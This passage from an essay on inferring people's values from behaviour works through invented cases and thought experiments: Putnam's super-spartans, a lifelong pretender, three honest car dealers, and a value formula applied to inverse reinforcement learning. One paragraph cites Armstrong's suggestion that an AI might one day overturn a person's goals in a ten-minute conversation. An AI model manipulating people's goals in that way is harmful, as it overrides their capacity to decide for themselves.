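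Defenders can also argue that a claim about *every* case has to hold in strange ones too. The ring is a fair objection to "Ruth would never steal, whatever happened", but it is less relevant to "Ruth is honest in the situations she is likely to meet". R. M. Hare argued similarly in 1981 that our everyday moral principles suit the cases we normally face, so it is no great fault if they give odd results in bizarre ones.

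Jonathan Dancy was more sceptical in a 1985 article. He argued that an imaginary case contains only the details its author supplies, while a real one has endless others, any of which may change what matters, so we may learn little about a real case from a verdict about an imaginary one. In 1988 Shelly Kagan criticised the related habit of comparing two cases that differ in a single feature and assuming that the feature makes the same difference everywhere. He called this the *additive fallacy*. For example, a stranger's pain might matter a great deal to Ruth if he has done nothing wrong, but hardly at all if he has just robbed her. If an experimenter finds that his pain matters little to her in one bare room, we can't assume that it matters equally little in every other situation.

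In a 2011 article on how outlandish imaginary cases can be, Jakob Elster distinguished the worry that such cases are irrelevant to principles meant for our own world from the worry that we can't judge them reliably. The second worry seems more damaging to value claims. Neither Ruth nor her friends know what she would do after a year with the ring, because a year of invisibility would change her life in ways nobody has seen. She can say straight away whether she now thinks it would be all right to steal while invisible. Her answer is evidence of what she endorses, but only weak evidence of how she would behave.

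How far a case departs from reality also matters. *Experiment THIS!*, an essay on thought experiments, quotes Derek Parfit's distinction between "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, and those that are "merely technically impossible". The ring, like Lewis's sorcerer, is a poor guide to what Ruth will do, so her friends should look for a more ordinary case that removes the same motive. A wallet in an empty street takes away most of the fear of getting caught, and her friends can really leave one there.

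## What lies behind the behaviour, and what people would do in new conditions

Suppose Ruth's friends do leave a wallet in an empty street, and she takes it to its owner. They have now seen her act honestly when she had little reason to fear being caught if she didn't, but they don't know what she thought or felt on the way. Some philosophers hold that such thoughts and feelings are part of valuing something. Others identify the value with whatever inside her produced the behaviour. The dispute matters in practice when her friends want to predict what she will do in conditions nobody has tried.

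### People who never show pain

The best-known argument that behaviour can fail to show a person's state of mind is about pain. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone else, but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They may admit to being in pain, but only in a pleasant, even voice. He also imagined "super-super-spartans", who never admit to pain and pretend not to know the word "pain". One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

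Putnam was attacking *logical behaviourism*. Its early defenders held that all talk about the mind could be translated into talk about actual and possible behaviour. Later defenders claimed only that the meaning of "pain" guarantees some link between pain and behaviour, perhaps one that holds only normally. If the story about the silent Spartans makes sense, both versions are false.

Putnam compared pain to a disease. Doctors used to recognise polio by its symptoms, but after researchers discovered the virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam argued that "polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms. He saw pain likewise as the normal cause of wincing and groaning, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

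A behaviourist might object that nobody could find out whether the silent Spartans were in pain. Putnam answered with another science-fiction case. Suppose that scientists detect waves from human brains that they can decode into unspoken thoughts, and that the same code turns the Spartans' waves into fluent complaints about pain. It would be perverse to put this down to chance. We accept for similar reasons that there is cadmium in the sun, although nobody has sampled it. Putnam allowed that later evidence could overturn the conclusion, for example if a second kind of wave decoded into gloating about how well the Spartans were fooling us.

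The case is extremely contrived but a fair objection to a claim about what a word means. It doesn't show that wincing is poor evidence of pain in people who have no reason to hide it. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* adds that few behaviourists thought everybody in pain must behave in the same obvious way. Most claimed only that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. Putnam's story seems to contain such a difference. He imagines a super-spartan who adopts our way of life, begins to show pain normally, and reports that the pain is no worse than before. If a silent Spartan would also start to wince after converting, he is disposed to behave differently from somebody who feels nothing, although we would have to change his whole outlook to see the difference.

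### The lifelong pretender

In the opposite case, a person shows the behaviour without the state of mind. Lionel, another invented example, noticed as a boy that people trust those who are kind, and decided to pass as kind himself. He visits the sick, remembers birthdays and gives away a tenth of his salary. He feels nothing for any of these people, and he is bored when he sits with a dying neighbour. He keeps this up without a lapse until he dies at 84, and the whole village comes to his funeral.

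Lionel is a mimic, like the carer who was kind only for pay, but he is kind only for the sake of his reputation. His case proves that someone can have a perfect record of kindness and still be completely indifferent. But he would have behaved differently in some circumstances that never arose. For example, he would have walked past a stranger drowning at night if nobody would hear of it. The invariant reading can therefore distinguish him from Ruth in the same way as it distinguishes Colm from her.

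Lionel would be harder to detect if he would have saved the stranger too, at great risk and with no hope of credit. But people pretend in order to get something, and if nothing he could gain or lose would ever have made him stop, "pretender" seems the wrong word for him. He would be more like the person in Hurley's example, whom somebody has conditioned to do favours in every possible circumstance. He would still lack the feelings that go with kindness, and whether he would value other people's welfare depends on how much those feelings count.

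None of this gives Ruth's friends a reason to suspect her. A real Lionel would have to keep up the act for seventy years, and judge correctly each time whether anyone might find out. Milder cases are common, though, such as a manager who is warm to his staff until he hands in his notice.

### Counting thoughts and feelings

Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief, discussed earlier, can deal with both cases. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), he counted a person's experiences and trains of thought, as well as her outward behaviour, among the dispositions that make up a belief. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) extends the account to other attitudes, including valuing, under the motto "To have an attitude is, at root, to live a certain way."

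For example, someone who values her marriage will probably say so if asked. She will also put time into working through quarrels without resenting it, give no serious thought to affairs, and feel alarmed if her husband seems to grow distant. Schwitzgebel calls a cluster like this a *stereotype*, meaning the properties people would regard as characteristic of the attitude. To have the attitude is mainly to match the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter, though some attitudes have further conditions, such as knowing that it is raining, which requires that it actually be raining.

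On this account Lionel doesn't value other people's welfare, or does so only in a thin sense, because he lacks all the inward dispositions. The account also handles attitudes that people hide the way the Spartans hide pain, though Schwitzgebel doesn't offer it as a theory of pain itself. For example, a father who loves his children may think that showing it would spoil them. He still matches much of the stereotype, because he lies awake when they are ill and feels proud when they do well.

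He may also still have his outward dispositions, masked by his principles. Schwitzgebel imagines a planet whose inhabitants guard their only pool of water with devices that stop anything from dissolving in it. Sugar never dissolves there, but it is still soluble. The Spartans' determination to hide their pain similarly masks their disposition to show it.

Schwitzgebel calls his account *superficial*. An account is superficial if it identifies an attitude with a pattern in what people do, think and feel, and *deep* if it identifies the attitude with something underneath that explains the pattern. To separate the two, he imagines that aliens arrive from Beta Hydri. They trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, praise each other for doing so, and feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds. We know nothing about what is inside them. Most people would say without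 hesitation that they value molybdenum over gold. A philosopher who thinks valuing requires a particular inner mechanism would have to find out what is inside the aliens before agreeing.

The example is persuasive, and the superficial account also works well for people who only partly have an attitude. Moore (2023) says in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that such cases are Schwitzgebel's main argument for his view of belief. Barak, who was too depressed to respond to Abby, fits the stereotype of valuing a partnership in a few ways but departs from it in many, so we don't have to give a yes or no answer about whether he values the partnership.

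The account has more trouble with explanation. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue". In *Dispositions*, an encyclopedia entry for clinical psychologists, Romero and Craver use the joke to argue that if having a disposition just *is* showing a certain regularity, the disposition can't explain the regularity. Ruth's friends think she returned the wallet *because* she values honesty, and that sounds like more than "she returned it because she is the sort of person who does that".

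Schwitzgebel could reply that the second explanation is better than it sounds. If a man loses his temper when somebody calls him a dweeb, learning that he is hot-tempered is informative, because he might have been a calm man having a terrible day. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether he would lose his temper in a situation unlike any he has met.

### Values as causes

On the rival view, a value is the inner state that produces the pattern of behaviour. A person could then have the value without showing the pattern, as a patient can have a virus without symptoms. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several accounts of this inner state.

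Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defended a reward-based theory of desire in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Roughly, to desire something for its own sake is for your brain to treat it as a reward, so that getting it strengthens the habits and thoughts that led to it. Acting to get the thing and enjoying it are normal effects of the desire, much as a rash is an effect of measles. If Ruth's brain treats "the owner has his wallet back" as a reward and Lionel's responds only to "people admire me", they have different desires, even if they act alike. The theory can also explain the unwilling addict, since the drug may act directly on the brain's learning system and so build a very strong habit without an equally strong desire.

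Other proposals also draw on research into learning from reward. Sotala suggests that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its running estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to.

In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, the idea that inborn and fairly crude reward circuits gradually shape many separate habits of thought, each active in particular contexts. Suppose a toddler hands over a toy and the other child laughs, which feels good. This slightly strengthens whatever he was thinking at the time. After many such episodes, he may plan ahead to please people without thinking about how it will make him feel. If the theory is right, a person's kindness should depend on the kinds of situation in which he learned it, which would fit the if–then profiles that Mischel and Shoda found.

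Shard theory is still a hypothesis about how people learn. It assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this ignores decades of evidence that people partly inherit their values. This evidence doesn't refute the theory by itself, since genes could influence values by making laughter more rewarding for some children than for others. But it means two people with the same upbringing might end up with different values.

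*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) hypothesizes instead that values are primarily social products that exist in the brain as webs of associations between words and ideas. On this view, values are only loosely connected to inborn drives and can change independently of them. This helps explain how somebody can stop eating meat after reading a book, even though she enjoys the taste as much as before.

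These proposals can't all be the whole truth, and none has strong direct evidence. That supports Schwitzgebel's complaint, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, that the search for inner representations commits people to a "cartoon sketch of the mind". Ruth's friends should therefore be wary of defining her values by any particular mechanism. They can still accept that something causes her behaviour and that it matters what the cause is.

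### Three honest car dealers

Gareth, Helen and Omar are invented dealers who sell used cars in the same town. For ten years each of them has told every buyer about worn brakes. Gareth does it because he is afraid of getting caught in a lie. Helen doesn't want her customers to have accidents. Omar cares about telling the truth for its own sake. Two new situations are enough to separate them:

| | Gareth | Helen | Omar |
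|---|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes, and the buyer lives nearby | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| Worn brakes, and the buyer is taking the car abroad tomorrow | Lies | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| The car has had three owners, not two, which makes no difference to the buyer but is easy to check | Tells the truth | Lies | Tells the truth |

The second row shows the familiar difference between Ruth and Colm. In the third row, more surprisingly, Helen is less honest than Gareth, even though she has the kindest motive. If someone tells the truth out of concern for others, that concern gives her no reason to avoid a harmless lie. It may even give her a reason to tell one, for example to assure a nervous customer that he has chosen well.

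We could watch the dealers sell cars with worn brakes to neighbours for ten more years and learn none of this. If they began to sell online to buyers abroad, we might learn it within a week. Knowing the cause of a pattern is useful because it gives us some idea, in advance, of the conditions in which the pattern will stop holding.

Their employer doesn't have to wait for a failure to learn their motives, because motives also affect what people pay attention to. Gareth may ask where a buyer lives before mentioning the brakes, while Helen may ask whether the buyer drives his children to school. If a customer finds a fault that nobody could have known about, Gareth will probably be relieved that it isn't his responsibility, and Helen will probably be worried about the customer.

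The cause that matters is the current one, which may differ from the one that started the pattern. Gareth began telling the truth out of fear, but he may have done it for so long that he would now feel wrong doing anything else, even with a buyer he will never see again. In that case he has become more like Omar.

### From known values to unknown ones

People often predict each other's values in new situations. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health, rather than from watching him avoid scorpions.

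The philosopher De Font-Reaulx, writing about how a computer could learn what people want, describes a *value generalisation problem*. People care about far more outcomes than they will ever have a chance to respond to, including some that have never happened to anyone. Statistics can help where there are plenty of similar cases, as when a music service guesses what a listener will like, but not with an unprecedented disaster. His solution relies on the fact that people value many things as means to other things. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and thinks a vaccine would help, we can infer that she values being vaccinated. If we see her getting a flu jab, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu.

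He gives a formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σᵢ Impact(*o*, *xᵢ*)

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and each *xᵢ* is something else that *o* might affect. The impact is the expected value of what happens regarding *xᵢ* if *o* occurs, minus its expected value if *o* doesn't, both according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. If she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she believes she is already immune, it is worth nothing to her.

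The probabilities have to describe what Miriam thinks the vaccine itself would do. Vaccinated people may also wash their hands more often, and she shouldn't attribute the effects of handwashing to the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks what would happen if someone intervened to make *o* true without changing its causes, which is close to Woodward's notion of an intervention.

The same formula reproduces the dealers' behaviour. Suppose a lie is worth 20 to each of them in extra profit. Gareth assigns a value of −100 to getting caught and thinks a lie to a local buyer carries a 30% risk of it, so telling the truth is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to him. When the buyer is going abroad, he puts the risk at 1%, so the truth is worth 1 − 20 = −19 and he lies. Helen assigns a value of −100 to a buyer being injured and thinks a lie about the brakes carries a 30% risk of injury wherever the buyer lives.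 The truth about the brakes is therefore always worth 10 to her, but the truth about the number of owners is worth −20. Omar assigns a value of 30 to telling the truth for its own sake, so it is worth 10 to him every time.

With a local buyer and worn brakes, the total is 10 for all three, so a utility function that records only this total can't distinguish them. De Font-Reaulx makes this criticism of *inverse reinforcement learning*, a common AI technique in which a computer infers what someone finds rewarding from their actions. He thinks it would naturally conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would similarly conclude that every honest dealer is like Omar.

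This is a real advance on a plain ranking of outcomes, and it explains why we can be so sure about the scorpion. The proposal is less helpful where people differ. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a venomous sting, so the inference about the cousin needs no information about him in particular. Inferring a basic value from behaviour is much harder. Miriam may have had the jab because her employer insisted, and Mindermann and Armstrong's result about planners and rewards means that behaviour alone could never rule out every alternative. De Font-Reaulx's method combines the behaviour with what the observer already knows. If Ben hates anchovies and takes a tin of them off the shelf, he probably thought it was tuna. This is sensible, but the observer can only draw that conclusion by already knowing that Ben hates anchovies.

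I think most readers of the neuroscience would say he also goes too far in calling the evidence that the brain computes expected values "overwhelming", given the doubts that Hayden and Niv raised. And people sometimes keep wanting a means after it has stopped serving its end, like a man who keeps saving for retirement after he has retired. The formula can represent him by giving saving a value of its own, but only after someone has noticed that he is still saving.

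### When the circumstances change a great deal

Predicting what people will want is even harder when a harmless activity acquires new effects. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of a friendly ten-minute conversation with somebody you disagree with. Almost everyone approves of such conversations, and most people disapprove of brainwashing. The two are now easy to tell apart because hardly anyone can overturn another person's goals in ten minutes. Armstrong notes that people have fallen in love in less time, and suggests that an AI might one day be able to overturn someone's goals that quickly.

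He concludes that people's approval of conversation rests on an assumption about what conversations can do, and that it is hard to tell how much they would still approve without that assumption. So far, people have shown that they approve of persuasion only where persuasion is weak. We can't tell from their behaviour whether they value open discussion or deciding for themselves, because the two have nearly always gone together.

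Armstrong later argued with Alex Turner about whether people keep their values through changes like this. He pointed to contraception. People used to have something like a joint value, "have children and enjoy sex", and many now pursue only the second half. Armstrong suspects that if we look back and say people really valued the enjoyment, we say so because that is the part that survived. He thinks a survey from before contraception would have produced very mixed answers.

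Turner was more optimistic. He asked whether someone choosing among pills that would each give her different values would pick one that left her with almost none of her present ones. She presumably wouldn't if she understood what the pills did. He believes that people cope well with new ways of understanding the world because of how they learn during their lives.

The pills are a good test of what a person wants to want, which is what Lewis took valuing to be. They are a worse test of whether her values will last, because we rarely face a labelled choice. Nobody who took up contraception, for example, had to decide whether to give up an old value. Armstrong accepts that people "sorta-kinda maintain and adjust their values", so he and Turner may disagree mainly about how much adjustment to call a change. Asking people, before a change arrives, what they would count as losing the value could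 make the dispute more definite.

### Kindness after reflection

Nate Soares, another writer on AI, has argued that human kindness depends on many accidents of our history. He was arguing that artificial minds are unlikely to develop it, but his argument rests on claims about people. He supposes that our kinder ancestors had more surviving children, perhaps because others trusted them as allies. But they might have won that trust in other ways, such as by building a reputation for keeping their word. Even creatures that do care about each other could differ greatly, for example in how long their patience lasts and what sorts of cheating they notice. He also thinks we may feel other people's pain partly because we imagine their minds with the same mental machinery we use to understand our own.

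Kindness depends on accidents of history, but it may still be durable in people who already have it. A person's native language depends on such accidents too, and it usually lasts her whole life.

Soares's point about reflection is more worrying for a claim about human values. A man may greatly enjoy sneering at his political opponents while feeling a faint doubt about it. If he thinks about it for long enough, the doubt may win, even though the pleasure was always much stronger. Similarly, many people who would jump into a pond to save a child in front of them feel no such urge to save one they can't see. On noticing this, one person may start to care about distant children, while another may decide that the original urge was only an instinct. We might not be able to predict these responses from how strongly each person felt beforehand.

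### When the concepts change

Some changes alter the concepts people use to express their values. Philosophers and AI researchers call the set of concepts a person uses to divide up the world an *ontology*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that a better ontology can leave a value with nothing clear to apply to. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may learn to think of every decision under uncertainty as a kind of bet, including getting out of bed. She will then find it hard to keep disapproving of betting as such.

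Ngo argues that people's values began as rough rules for satisfying inborn drives, and that such rules tend to use messy concepts. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022) he describes two people who start with nearly the same value, that it is wrong to coerce others. Both come to see the mind as a collection of parts that put pressure on one another, for instance by causing guilt, but they draw very different conclusions. One decides that only coercion between people matters. The other decides that he has been coercing himself, and stops forcing himself to do his duty. Ngo also mentions people who lose their belief in God, change their minds about free will, or decide that consciousness is an illusion.

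He doesn't describe all such changes as losses. His later essay *Value systematization* compares them to replacing a set of beliefs with simpler ones that apply more widely. Before Darwin, people had some notion that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, but it was mixed up with ideas about a creator. Biologists who adopted Darwin's notion thought the old one had never been clear enough. Similarly, someone with two conflicting moral rules may find a principle that covers both. There may have been no fact beforehand about how she ought to settle the conflict.

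People who disagree with Ngo point out that many values survive a change in concepts. Physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics, and people didn't stop caring about each other when they learned that they consist of atoms. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes people building each new set of concepts on the previous one, which may be why most such changes have little effect on their values.

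One critic compared losing one's faith to the disappointment of a boy who comes home expecting a cake and finds that his mother had no time to bake it. His beliefs have changed, but he still likes cake. Others replied that the comparison fails because believers often think God is what *makes* other things good. The critic also suggested that we might define values as whatever survives a change of concepts. That would protect the claim that values survive, but only by making it impossible to test, like a ceteris paribus clause that excuses every failure.

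Ruth's treatment of wasps shows how far the comparison with the cake holds. Suppose she reads convincing evidence that wasps feel nothing, and starts to swat them. She may still value not hurting others as much as before, and anyone who knew why she used to carry wasps outside could have predicted the change, with or without de Font-Reaulx's formula. Now suppose she becomes convinced that nobody, including the people at the bottom of her lift shafts, feels anything in the way she had always imagined. Her reason for sparing both wasps and people relied on an idea of feeling that she no longer accepts, and what she does next depends on which idea replaces it. Her friends may be fairly sure that she would go on checking the shaft, but nothing they have seen her do has tested that.
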